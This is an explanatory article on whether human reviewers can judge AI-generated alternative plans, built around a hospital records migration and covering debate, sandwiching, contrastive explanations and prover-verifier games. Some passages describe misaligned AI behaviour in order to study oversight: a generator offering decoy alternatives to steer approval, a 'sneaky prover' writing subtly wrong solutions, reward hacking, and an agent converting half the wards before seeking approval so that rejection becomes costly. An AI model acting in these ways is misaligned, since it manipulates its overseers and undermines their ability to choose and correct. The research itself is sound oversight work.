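# Can people check machine-generated alternatives to a proposed plan?

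## What it means to check a plan against a machine-generated alternative

Checking a plan against a machine-generated alternative means comparing it with a second plan for the same goal, written by an AI system, before deciding whether to approve it. AI safety researchers are interested in this practice because AI systems now draft plans that the people responsible for them cannot easily judge on their own. The practice works as oversight only if people compare the plans well.

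Suppose a hospital's operations director has to choose between two plans for moving patient records to a new computer system. One AI system proposes doing it in a single weekend. Staff would switch to paper at six on Friday evening, engineers would copy all the records across, and the new system would take over at six on Monday morning. A second AI system, given the same goal, proposes moving a few wards each week over six weeks, with both computer systems running side by side until the end.

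The weekend move is the proposal, the plan that needs approval. The staged move is the alternative, and the system that produced it is the generator. A different system wrote the proposal in this case, although a single system could write both. The director is the reviewer, who can accept the proposal, choose the alternative or reject both. Her criteria are what matters to the hospital, such as the risk to patients, the cost, and whether staff can go back to the old records if something breaks.

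To choose, she has to make three judgements. The first is whether the staged move would work at all. Running two systems side by side needs a link that keeps medication lists identical in both, and the plan fails if nobody can build that link in time. The second is whether the staged move is better than the weekend move. It could work and still be worse, because six weeks of entering data twice tires staff and causes new mistakes. The third is whether these two plans are a fair set of options. A generator might produce a weak alternative that makes the proposal look good, or leave out the plan an experienced engineer would have thought of first, perhaps a trial on one ward.

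Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give an example of how these judgements interact. A traveller asks where to go on holiday and is told "Alaska". From that answer alone, it is hard to tell whether a better one exists. A rival suggestion, Bali, is warmer and seems better, until someone points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. But an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so Bali is possible after all. The traveller could rank the two places from the start and was wrong only about whether a trip to Bali was possible. Irving and colleagues point out that a person who can rank pairs of destinations will end up with the best one, so long as the rival always names a better destination when there is one. That condition depends on which options are offered, and it is plausible for a rival rewarded for winning but much less so for a generator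 that isn't rewarded for beating the proposal.

A set can be unfair even when every statement in it is true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that an overseer may verify the right proposition and still be left with an interpretation that the AI system chose strategically. "Six weeks of disruption" and "never more than a few wards at a time" both describe the staged move accurately, but the first would make the director less inclined to choose it and the second more inclined.

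### Why anyone would review plans this way

A reviewer who sees only one plan has nothing to compare it with. The weekend move puts the whole hospital on paper for 60 hours, and the director may not know whether that is a lot until she sees a plan that puts each ward on paper for an afternoon.

The other reason is that the outcome may come too late to learn from. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) says that results can be hard for people to evaluate directly when the domain is very technical or complex, or when the effects are delayed, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. A hospital may find out months later that some allergy records never copied across. It also moves its records only once, so nobody will see how the other plan would have gone.

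All this assumes that judging a plan is easier than writing one. Leike and colleagues make that assumption for many tasks, though not all. For a yes-or-no question, they note, evaluating the answer may be no easier than producing it, because there is so little to evaluate. "Is the staged move better?" is such a question. They argue that evaluation is easier again if the person also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. So a bare recommendation from a second system probably won't help the director much. She needs the alternative itself, in a form that is legible (she can understand what it does and how it differs from the proposal) and checkable (she can find out, with the time and knowledge she has, whether the claims made for it are true).

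People already do something close to this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who use software agents draft plans jointly with them before handing over the work, partly to make later oversight easier. But Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that approving a high-level plan does not let a person catch an error in a low-level command, and that a request for approval after an irreversible step only notifies the person. For example, if the engineers have already wiped the old system, the director's opinion of the staged move can no longer change what happens.

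### Approving an action and training a system

The director's choice determines what the hospital does. A developer could also record the choice and use it to train the generator, so that later plans look more like the ones reviewers picked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how the person in the loop authorises consequential actions and how the same interactions can supply data for further training.

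Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that much research on oversight treats it as a source of training signals, while in deployment the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In the original proposal for debate, a human judges the arguments during training, and the trained systems can then give their answers without debating. More recently, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate mainly as a way to label answers for reward, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses it to reduce reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing the task well. Good results of this kind do not show that a hospital director who reads a debate will choose better.

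Mistakes also have different consequences in the two uses. A wrong approval harms one hospital, while a consistent mistake in training gives the system something to exploit. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games, in which an agent trained against a fixed model of human preferences kept improving according to that model while its actual game score collapsed. If directors tend to like plans with tidy timetables, training on their choices will produce tidier timetables, whether or not the moves get safer. Random slips are probably less harmful in training, where they can average out over many judgements, than in a one-off approval.

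### Basic terms

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) add in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that the supervision has to stay effective once the systems pass broadly human-level performance.

In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers or plans and a judge decides between them. One system would defend the weekend move and attack the staged one, the other would argue the opposite, and the director would pick the winner.

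In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as the comparison condition for debate. Experimenters commonly assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

A critique is a statement of what is wrong with an output, written to help someone judge it. For example, a critic might point out that the weekend move has no tested way to return to the old system. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for a comparison of two candidate responses that ends with the critic's own answer.

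In recursive review, an AI helps the reviewer, and somebody reviews that help too. In one version, recursive reward modelling, people train assistants on simpler evaluation tasks and then use those assistants to evaluate a more capable system. In another, people judge critiques of critiques.

Double consultancy, a variant of consultancy, is closer than debate to the hospital director's position. The judge reads arguments for both answers side by side, but neither adviser rebuts the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes double consultancy as a baseline. Comparing the results with those of debate gives an estimate of how much the rebuttals add.

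### Sandwiching

To test these methods, somebody has to know which plan is better so that the experimenters can score the result, but the reviewer must not know. Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a design for this, called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements.

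Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into an experimental procedure. Non-experts work with a model until they are satisfied that it does the task reliably. They can't use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. The experts then judge how well the non-experts did, and the researchers revise the method and try again. In the hospital's case, ward managers who have never moved a database would choose between plans with a model's help, and engineers who have run many such moves would then mark their choices. The experts' judgments let researchers find mistakes without waiting for the consequences. The researchers eventually want a method reliable enough to use without the experts.

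Their first test was simpler, with an answer key in place of the experts. Ten people, five for each task, answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. One set of questions came from specialised exams, and the other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words that the participants had only five minutes to consult. With the assistant they scored about 10 percentage points better than the model alone, and up to 36 points better than they did unaided. This 2022 result is encouraging, but answering exam questions is very different from judging a plan. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) comes closer by applying sandwiching to a planning document, the list of requirements for a software product. It measures how close the result under a non-expert's supervision comes to the result under an expert's.

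One commenter on Cotra's post thought the most likely failure was a system whose results look good to human supervisors without being good, and she agreed that this was a major problem to watch for. Sandwiching can expose that failure only to the extent that the experts can see it. If the engineers share the ward managers' blind spot, both groups will approve a bad plan. A further difficulty is that an expert's verdict on a plan is itself a forecast, since an engineer who prefers the staged move has not seen either move happen.

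### What would count as success

A method of review succeeds if reviewers accept fewer bad plans without rejecting more good ones or spending more time than they can spare. The rate of bad approvals is not enough by itself, because a director who rejects every AI plan will never approve a bad one. The two errors are usually called over-reliance, accepting machine advice that is wrong, and under-reliance, rejecting machine advice that is right. Average accuracy can hide the difference between them. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest human advisers deceived judges 40% of the time, but judges did much better when the adviser argued for the correct answer.

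Zhang and colleagues set formal limits on both errors. A review meets them if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, and accepts a true claim from an honest system with probability at least 1 − γ. They show that extra checks make accepting a false claim less likely but rejecting a true one more likely. Suppose that the staged move has to satisfy 20 requirements and breaks exactly one, and that the director checks 18 of them at random. If she makes no mistakes in those checks, she misses the flaw 10% of the time. Now suppose that the plan is sound, that each check has an independent 2% chance of wrongly showing a failure, and that one failure is enough for rejection. She will reject the good plan about 30% of the time, since 1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.30.

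A target for time is harder to set because time also affects errors. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that review quality can fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. Zhu and Cai would measure cognitive load and recovery from failures as well as time and detection. Wen and colleagues record how long people take, how confident they feel and how often they are right. Measuring confidence is useful only alongside accuracy, because a director can become more confident without being right more often.

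A fair test also needs a baseline, ideally the same kind of reviewer looking at the proposal alone for the same length of time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, similarly avoid mistaking existing knowledge for an effect of the debate. They record what judges believe beforehand and arrange for about half of them to start with a mistaken view of the topic. The judges then choose between one true and one false statement, as is common in debate experiments, so one of the two options is always correct. The hospital's two plans could both be bad. Accuracy on true-false pairs measures how well people compare the options they are given, but not whether they would notice that the best option is missing.

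The evidence comes from mathematical work, controlled experiments and field studies. The mathematical work shows what a reviewer could achieve under stated assumptions about errors and incentives. In the experiments, people judge machine-made plans, see alternatives presented in different ways, hear advisers argue for rival options or read AI critiques. Researchers can count the mistakes, though the questions usually have known answers. Field studies from medicine, courts, military planning and software development show reviewers working on real decisions, where people seldom find out how the rejected option would have turned out. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of safeguards for AI agents, says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step supervision for agents in production, because open-ended work often lacks steps with verifiable answers.

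## What makes an alternative readable and checkable

A plan can be readable without being checkable. Suppose the staged move comes with a forecast that nurses will enter every order twice for six weeks and that the extra work will cause no more than three medication errors. The director understands the forecast, but she can't find out before the move whether it is true, because nobody has tried double entry with her staff.

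A plan can also be checkable without being readable. The engineers' version of the staged move might be a file of 4,000 copying jobs, each with a start time, a server and a list of records. Nobody could tell from reading it what happens to the maternity ward on a Tuesday. But a short program can confirm in seconds that the jobs copy every record exactly once and that no two run on the same server at the same time. If the director trusts the program, she can rely on those two facts without understanding the file.

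Researchers often use the word "legibility" for both readability and checkability. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, use it for reasoning that is "clear and easy to check". Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, note that some researchers define it by whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, and others by how well a weak model catches wrong answers. The difference matters to a reviewer because an alternative that is hard to read needs a different remedy from one that is hard to check. Rewriting the forecast about medication errors in plainer words wouldn't help the director check it, but a trial on one ward might.

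### Features that help a reviewer

Both plans should have the same goal and start from the same assumptions. If the weekend move assumes 40 engineers and the staged move assumes 60, the director is comparing two budgets as well as two schedules. Shared assumptions can still be false. If both plans relied on an export function in the old system that doesn't work, comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem, and either choice would fail. Requiring the same goal also rules out alternatives to the goal itself, such as keeping the old system for another year.

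It also helps if the plans differ in only a few places, because the director can then concentrate on those. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) applies this idea to smart homes. If Alice finds a lamp on that she expected to be off, the software looks for the smallest change that would have kept it off. It generally discards changes she couldn't make, such as different weather, and ranks the rest partly by how little they alter. The 17 people in the study preferred these explanations when they wanted to fix a problem, but preferred a plain account of the cause when short of time. The director may well be short of time too and might share that preference, but a smart-home study is weak evidence about hospitals.

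A short list of differences can leave out the one that matters, so it has to cover assumptions as well as steps. Suppose the generator offers a second weekend plan whose only changed step is that copying starts at eight on Friday evening instead of six. The generator moved the start because it assumed a network twice as fast, and the plan fails without one. Highlighting the changed step would draw the director's attention to the start time rather than the network. Asking for few differences also favours small variations on the proposal over larger changes such as the staged move.

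Drawbacks and risks are easier to compare on one scale. Suppose the hospital has 20 wards. The weekend move puts all of them on paper for 60 hours, a total of 1,200 ward-hours, while a staged move puts each ward on paper for four hours, a total of 80. The staged move looks far better, but this scale leaves out six weeks of double entry. It also counts an hour in intensive care the same as an hour in a skin clinic. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) observe in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* that plans often disappoint people because the planner and the user evaluate them differently. A common scale can hide that disagreement, so the director needs to see what went into the total.

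Claims should also be separate enough to check one at a time. For example, an engineer can test the claim "The link updates medication lists within a minute" without reading the rest of the plan. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes software that breaks written reasoning into explicit changes of state and individual claims, checks some with fixed rules and others with a language model, and reports where the errors are. The software improved results over strong prompting methods on competition mathematics, planning tasks and puzzles about family relationships. But checking claims one at a time can miss conflicts between them. Every ward may be able to spare two nurses for training, but not all on the same Thursday. People also can't check a claim that the plan leaves out. Roytburg and colleagues point out that reasoning can be coherent from one step to the next and still skip a step that only a strong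 model could fill in.

Finally, a plan should state how uncertain its estimates are. "Copying will take 50 hours" sounds safe for a 60-hour weekend, but "between 40 and 70 hours" shows the director that she may run out of time. She can't test that range on a single move, since 45 hours and 65 hours would both fit it. She would need a record of the generator's earlier forecasts. Without one, a generator could avoid being wrong by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

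### Asking "why this rather than that?"

Instead of leaving the choice of alternative to the generator, the director could ask for one by questioning the proposal. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, sort explanations by the question they answer: what led to an outcome, why the system didn't reach a different one, or how to get a better one. The director might ask, "Why does the emergency department move on Friday rather than on Monday?" This is a question of the second kind, which researchers call contrastive. Krarup and colleagues built a system that answers such questions with a second plan.

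The system works from a planning model, a formal description of the starting state, the available actions, the goal and the way to measure cost. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the state. The director's question would go through five steps:

1. She picks a question template and fills in the details, here the emergency department and the two days.
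2. The software turns the question into a constraint, φ. Any acceptable plan must now move the emergency department on Monday.
3. It adds the constraint to the original model, Π, to make a restricted model, written Π × φ. Every plan for the restricted model is also a plan for the original one, and satisfies φ as well.
4. The same planner solves the restricted model. Its solution is the alternative.
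5. A separate program checks the alternative against the original model, and the interface displays the two plans side by side with their costs. Colours mark the actions that are new, removed, rescheduled or unchanged.

She can then question the new plan and add another constraint, or go back to the original and try something else. She might learn that moving the emergency department on Monday takes only two more hours, or that it means keeping the old servers for another month.

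Because the reviewer picks the contrast, the generator has less room to offer a weak alternative, though it still chooses among all the plans that meet her constraint. She will see only the alternatives she thinks to ask about, and she can ask only in terms the planner already has. If the model contains no action for a trial on one ward, for example, she can't ask why the plan doesn't include one.

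People do seem to ask contrastive questions about plans. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". They classed about 90% of all the questions as contrastive. In the largest group, 75 questions, people asked why a plan included some action rather than leaving it out, so someone who asks a contrastive question does not always have a rival plan in mind.

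In a second study, 20 volunteers imagined working in a warehouse where two robots move pallets between shelves. Ten used the full system, which showed an alternative next to the original plan, with the differences coloured and the costs highlighted. The other ten saw the plans side by side without the colouring or highlighting. Everyone could ask questions until they were satisfied, and then rated the explanations on a five-point scale. The median rating was 4.0 ("somewhat agree" that the explanations were satisfying) for the full system and 3.0 (neutral) for the other version. People with the full system also asked more questions, 5.1 on average against 3.7, and spent about three minutes longer.

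The study measured how satisfied the volunteers were but not whether they chose better plans. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is too small for a test on 20 people with a t of 5.57, and probably comes from treating each person's several ratings as independent. Some volunteers also asked for the logic behind particular actions, which side-by-side plans do not provide. Neither group saw evidence for and against each plan, a format that other researchers have tested.

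Krarup and colleagues also put 840 randomly generated questions to the planner, using standard test problems such as scheduling astronauts' work on a space station. The constraints usually added little to the planning time. On the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the originals, even though the questions were random. A planner that can't search everything may miss a good plan until a constraint narrows the search. A reviewer therefore has good reason to ask about alternatives even when she has no particular objection to the proposal. But the planner ran out of time on 86 of the questions, and it didn't prove for any of them that no plan existed. Its failure to find an alternative is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

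### When the reviewer and the planner picture the problem differently

The director may object to a plan because she is missing a fact. Suppose she sees no reason to move every ward in one weekend because she assumes the pharmacy could work with both systems for a while. She doesn't know that the pharmacy's dispensing machines can connect to only one record system at a time, but the planner's model includes this. If she asks for a staged plan, she will get one that is slow and expensive and includes the cost of a second set of machines, and she may not understand why.

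Model reconciliation explains the disagreement by showing the director where her picture of the problem differs from the planner's. Krarup and colleagues describe a version that Chakraborti and colleagues proposed in 2017, in which the software has both the planner's model and the user's. It looks for changes to the user's model that would make the proposed plan the best one under that model too, and presents those changes as the explanation, aiming to include no more than necessary. One sentence about dispensing machines might be enough for the director.

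The method assumes that the software knows what the user believes. Later work by Sreedharan loosens this assumption by seeking explanations that hold across a set of possible user models. Both versions also assume that the planner has found the best plan, but Krarup and colleagues note that finding it is undecidable for problems involving time and numerical quantities, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case.

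An explanation that works by changing the reviewer's mind can persuade her to give up a sound objection. This would happen to the director if she accepted the explanation and the dispensing machines could in fact connect to both systems. She should treat the explanation as one more claim to check, which a pharmacist can do with a phone call. In Krarup and colleagues' system, the user may instead decide that the planner's model is deficient and keep her own plan.

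### What a plan validator can settle

A plan validator is a program that simulates a plan against a planning model. It starts from the initial state and checks that each action's preconditions hold when the action is due, then applies the action's effects. The plan is valid if every condition holds and the final state meets the goal. Krarup and colleagues use a validator called VAL to check each alternative. The actions in their plans take time, so some conditions must hold at the start of an action and others throughout it. For example, a robot can set off for a shelf only if the shelf is free, and the route must stay connected for the whole trip.

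In the hospital, copying ward 7 might require that its staff have stopped entering orders. A validator would then reject a schedule that starts the copy at noon if the staff keep entering orders until 1 p.m. It would find this mistake as reliably in job 3,112 as in job 1, which no one can expect of a human reader.

A validator cannot check whether the model or the goal is right. If the model allows 30 minutes to copy a ward and the real figure is two hours, the validator will pass a schedule that fails on Friday night. If the goal covers medication lists and test results but not allergies, it will pass a plan that loses every allergy record. A valid plan may also be far from the best one.

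People who know the hospital have to judge those things, but the validator leaves them less to read: the goal and the assumptions, perhaps two pages, instead of 4,000 jobs. If the plan is written in ordinary language, a person or a program like the one in *VeryTrace* first has to translate it into formal terms. If the translation is wrong, the validator will check a different plan.

### How much the reviewer can afford to check

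With unlimited time, the director could check almost everything. She could call every hospital that has made a similar move, or pay engineers to rehearse both plans. Buck Shlegeris, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that this is the usual situation. He thinks the more central case for scalable oversight is an AI system that takes many actions, any one of which a person could eventually understand, though nobody has the resources to check them all that thoroughly. People tend to describe scalable oversight instead as a way to judge actions that humans could never understand. In the case Shlegeris describes, a method of oversight is useful if it helps people review actions better in the same amount of time.

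Shlegeris grants that if an action is so subtle that judging it would use up an AI project's whole budget, it makes no difference whether people are unable to judge it or just can't afford to. He finds this implausible for early transformative systems that aren't much smarter than people. A reader of his post agreed with the argument but pointed to a complication from the theory of debate, which is that some arguments are too long for anyone to check.

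If he is right, it makes little sense to call a claim checkable without saying how much time or money checking it would take. Suppose each of the two plans makes 20 claims, each claim takes ten minutes to check, and the director has three hours. She can check 18 of the 40. But if the plans have 14 claims in common, only 12 differ, six in each plan, and she can check all 12 in two hours. Alternatives with few differences are therefore practical because they make it faster to find out which plan is better, though not whether both are bad. In the remaining hour she can check six of the 14 shared claims. If one shared claim is false, she has a 57% chance (8 in 14) of not getting to it, and both plans depend on it.

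Shlegeris also separates throughput, how many reviews a budget will pay for, from latency, how long each review takes to arrive. The hospital has one decision to make, so it mainly worries about latency. A company whose AI agents propose 100 plans a day has to think about both. At three hours each, the reviews would take 300 hours a day, or about 38 people working full time. Shlegeris suggests studying how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources people put into it. For plans, that would mean giving similar reviewers ten minutes, an hour or a day, with and without an alternative.

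### Training models to write answers others can check

Another way to make alternatives easier to check is to train the generator to write for a reader who knows less than it does. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems, after finding that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow. The solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

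Their remedy was a game between two models. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which isn't given the answer key, estimates whether each one is correct. The prover is rewarded for solutions the verifier accepts, which must be correct when it plays a "helpful" role and incorrect when it plays a "sneaky" one. Training alternates between the two models, so that the verifier learns from the sneaky solutions of earlier rounds. The goal is to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that an ideal version of the game leads to both properties, but real models only approximate them.

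They then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and analysed 15,983 judgements. The longer the model was trained for correctness alone, the slower and less accurate people became at judging its solutions. With the game, people improved from round to round, and by the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. This is some of the most direct evidence that writing for a weak model can also help people.

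Training for legibility lowered accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the legible model and 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

The sneaky prover also improved. Its mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that learning or fatigue may have affected this result, since the ten people in the pilot saw the rounds in order over a month. In one late mistake, the prover translated the problem's words into the wrong equations. A plan validator would miss this kind of mistake too, because it checks the steps but assumes the model of the problem is correct. The method also needs training problems with known answers, which nobody has for a task like moving a hospital's records.

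In 2026, Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy. They left the problem-solving model unchanged and trained a second model, a translator, to rewrite its solutions in checkable form. The solver alone got 57.0% of a set of school problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. Their version of the 2024 method scored 22.3%, though they warn that its score may have been lower because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They used small, older models and did not test the results on people. The translator almost always kept the solver's final answer. That is easy to confirm when the answer is a number, but a two-page version of a 4,000-job schedule could keep the same finishing date and still leave out the assumption that makes that date possible.

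Roytburg and colleagues tested how well the written reasoning of 12 openly available models helps weaker models. They gave two small models partial solutions to mathematics, science and logic questions and recorded how often the small models finished them correctly. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar test, in which a model reads a solution cut off before its end and predicts the answer. Across more than 84,000 solutions, Roytburg and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped weak readers less, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). The most accurate model ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so a model can be both accurate and helpful to weaker readers.

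Brevity did not reliably predict a model's rank either. Several concise models ranked in the middle or near the bottom, and some that wrote at length and repeated themselves ranked near the top, probably because they spelled out steps that others skipped. The shorter of two plans may therefore be easier for the director to read but harder to check. However, all the readers in this study were models, and repetition that does not hinder a small model may tire a person. Roytburg and colleagues left out the commercial models GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their makers release only summaries of the reasoning, so a director who used one of them would have only a summary to check.

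## Theory of choosing between alternatives: reviewer error and a generator with its own aims

A single better alternative refutes the claim that a proposal is the best plan available. If the staged move is feasible and safer than the weekend move for the same money, then the weekend move isn't the best plan, whoever wrote it. But when a generator offers nothing better, the proposal may still not be the best, because the generator may have missed a better plan or found one and not shown it. Its failure to offer a better plan is evidence for the proposal only if it would probably have found one and shown it to the director if one existed.

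### What a failed search tells the reviewer

Suppose 30% of the proposals reaching a reviewer are poor, meaning that a clearly better plan exists. The generator finds and shows the better plan for 80% of the poor proposals, and when the reviewer sees it, she recognises it as better 75% of the time. She also wrongly flags 10% of the good proposals because she prefers an alternative that is no better. The table shows the results for 1,000 proposals under this process and under the same process with a weaker generator.

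| Out of 1,000 proposals | Generator finds 80% of better plans | Generator finds 20% of better plans |
|---|---|---|
| Poor and flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Poor and not flagged | 120 | 255 |
| Good but flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Good and not flagged | 630 | 630 |
| Share of unflagged proposals that are poor | 16% | 29% |

With the stronger generator, an unflagged proposal is about half as likely to be poor as one nobody has reviewed. With the weaker generator, the reviewer learns almost nothing from the search, and better judgement wouldn't help her much. If she recognised every better plan she saw, 28% of the unflagged proposals would still be poor. A generator that finds 80% of the better plans but shows her only a quarter of them gives 29%, the same as the weaker generator.

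In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) analyze the same inference in science. They prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory is evidence for the theory. The main assumptions are that when many alternatives exist, scientists are more likely to find one and less likely to have already hit on the right theory. But the failure is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and it may support that explanation more strongly. Suppose the director thinks she is equally likely to have the stronger or the weaker generator. When a proposal goes unflagged, the probability that she has the weaker one rises from 50% to 54%, and the proposal is poor with probability 23%.

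The proof also assumes that the number of alternatives is independent of the problem's difficulty. This is doubtful for plans, since a tight deadline leaves fewer workable plans and makes them harder to find. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version without that assumption. Neither proof shows how much evidence a failed search provides, which depends on how often the director's generator finds better plans when they exist. She could estimate this rate by giving the generator 25 old proposals for which engineers already know a better plan. If it finds 20 of those plans, its true rate is probably between 60% and 90%, provided that the old proposals resemble the new ones and the generator doesn't behave differently on tests.

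### How often a reviewer picks the better plan

The 75% recognition rate was an assumption, but a simple model shows how a figure like that could arise. Let the true values of plans follow a standard normal distribution, so that the average plan is worth 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The reviewer sees each plan's true value plus a random error with standard deviation s, and she picks the plan that looks better. With two plans, she picks the better one with probability

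½ + arcsin(1/√(1 + s²)) / π.

The true difference between the plans has a variance of 2, and her errors add 2s² to the variance of the difference she sees. The correlation between the true difference and the one she sees is therefore 1/√(1 + s²), and the formula gives the probability that the two have the same sign. At s = 1, when her errors are as large as the real variation among plans, she picks the better plan 75% of the time. At s = 2 she picks it 65% of the time, compared with 50% if she guessed.

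Many of the reviewer's mistakes are between plans of nearly equal value, where choosing the wrong one loses little value. A perfect judge choosing between two plans would get one worth 0.56 on average. The reviewer gets 0.40 at s = 1 and 0.25 at s = 2, so even a poor judge gains something by comparing.

### Why the chosen plan disappoints

More options help further, but they also lead the reviewer to overestimate the plan she picks. Suppose she picks the apparent best of ten plans at s = 1. She expects a plan worth 2.18 but on average gets one worth 1.09, because half the variation in what she sees is error, and so, on average, is half of the winner's apparent lead. That is still much better than the 0.40 she would get on average with two plans.

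Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. The option that looks best appears to be worth 0.85 on average, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally published, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time.

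They propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the reviewer moves each estimate towards the value of an average plan, and further when the estimate is less reliable. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar article from 2007, notes that both articles use this kind of analysis. In the model here, the reviewer divides each estimate by 1 + s². If all her estimates are equally noisy, this lowers her expectations without changing her choice.

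If some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can change the choice. Suppose the director rates the weekend move at 1.5 with an error of 0.5, because she has seen one before, and an unfamiliar alternative at 2.0 with an error of 1. The corrected values are 1.2 and 1.0, so she should keep the weekend move. A generator that searches widely will often produce plans unlike any the reviewer has seen, and she should discount her estimates of those plans most. To do that she needs to know how large her errors usually are, which is hard to learn from a decision the hospital makes only once.

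### Errors that cancel in a comparison

Some mistakes affect the ratings of both plans equally. If the director overestimates how fast nurses learn new software, she will overrate both the weekend move and the staged move, and the mistake won't affect which one she prefers. If r is the correlation between her errors on the two plans, the s in the formula becomes s√(1 − r). At s = 2 and r = 0.75 this is 1, and she picks the better plan 75% of the time instead of 65%. This is a good reason to compare plans side by side instead of scoring each one separately.

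For the same reason, a comparison can't show that both plans are bad. Suppose keeping the old computer system is worth 0, and the director knows it. At s = 2 she is right only 65% of the time about whether a given plan beats keeping the old system, however closely her errors on the two plans agree. She may rank the two plans correctly and still approve one that is worse than keeping the old system.

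Making the plans more alike doesn't necessarily make them easier to rank, because similar plans also have similar true values. If the true values also have a correlation of 0.75, the difference between them shrinks along with the error and her accuracy falls back to 65%, although her mistakes will do less harm. Cancellation helps most when two plans depend on the same uncertain facts but take different approaches.

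### When one party controls the options

The models so far assume that the reviewer's errors are random and that nobody chooses the options to exploit them. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, study a case where one party controls the reviewer's options. Their agenda setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and puts one proposal to a vote. If it fails, spending goes to a fallback level already set by law. Voters understand the proposal perfectly and approve it if it is at least as good for them as the fallback.

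A voter who wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally will approve anything up to 120 if the fallback is 80. If the fallback is 40, the limit rises to 160, and if it is zero, the setter can get 200, twice what the voter wants. A worse fallback therefore makes worse proposals acceptable, even though the voter makes no mistake. Romer and Rosenthal draw the "seemingly perverse" conclusion that most voters may be better off if the setter can levy some tax without asking them, because the fallback is then no longer zero.

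They suggest Oregon's school budgets as a test. School boards there needed voters' approval to spend above a legal limit, which was based on the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. Districts therefore had very different fallbacks for reasons unrelated to their current spending. The model predicts that, among otherwise similar districts whose fallback was below what the typical voter wanted, those with the lowest fallbacks would approve the largest budgets.

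The hospital would be in a similar position if its old system's supplier were about to stop fixing security faults. Almost any change would then be better than keeping the old system, and the director might approve a plan she would have rejected a year earlier. A second plan from the same generator may not help her. If training has rewarded the generator for getting a particular kind of plan approved, it can offer an alternative that is worse than the plan it favours, as in the experiments on decoy options described later.

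An AI agent may also be able to change the fallback, which Romer and Rosenthal's setter can't do. If it converts half the wards before asking for approval, rejecting the plan means running a hospital split between two systems, and the director will accept a worse plan to avoid that.

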